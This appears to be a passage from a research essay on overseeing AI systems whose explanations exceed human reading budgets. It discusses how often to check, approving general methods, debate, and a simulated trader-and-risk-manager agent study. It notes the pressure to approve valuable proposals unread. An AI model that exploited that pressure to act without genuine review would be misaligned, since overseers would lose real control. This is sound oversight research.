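If the share over budget stays low at wide gaps, even with misleading explainers, the system should explain its plan and ask, though it would still have to decide how often. *The Novelty Bottleneck* calculates that people who want at least an 80% chance of no mistakes between checks have to check every 22 steps if each step goes right 99% of the time, and every 223 steps if each goes right 99.9% of the time. At the higher reliability, a 10,000-step project would need about 45 requests instead of 450, so each explanation could be ten times longer for the same total reading. A more reliable system could therefore remain manageable for a while even as its explanations grew.

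If many individual decisions exceed the budget, the system could seek approval for a general method instead. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions lack arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify. Overseers would then have to restrict systems to arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or find reasons to trust what the models have learned from data. The head of security might spend eleven days reviewing a 5,120-step argument for a general procedure to replace broken ciphers. If the hospital group used the procedure 1,000 times, that would be about five steps per decision. But a flaw in it could recur 1,000 times, so she would want to test it on reversible cases first and keep auditing some results.

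The third option is for the system to do only what it can justify briefly. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, simulated this with two AI agents, a trader who proposed deals and a risk manager who approved them. Deals well within the risk limits could pass without an explanation. Acceptable deals close to the limits mostly failed unless the trader added a few specific claims the manager could check. With those claims, approvals recovered and the manager still approved few bad deals, even when it checked only some of the claims. The manager's rules required it to reject unexplained borderline deals, so the experiment shows how such a policy blocks acceptable deals more than how a manager would naturally behave.

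If the hospital goes without the over-budget proposals, it loses whatever benefit they would have brought. It can probably do without them if they account for 5% of proposals and 5% of the benefit, but if they account for half of the benefit, there will be strong pressure to approve them unread. The core study should therefore record what each decision is worth as well as how many steps it takes.

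A system could choose among these options without knowing the long-run growth rule by estimating, before it asks, whether the case at hand will fit the overseer's budget. Researchers could test those estimates by having people judge a random sample of cases, including some the system had classified as too long to explain. If the estimates were accurate, the system could explain the short cases, look for an approved method or a simpler plan for the long ones, and defer to a mentor only when it found neither.
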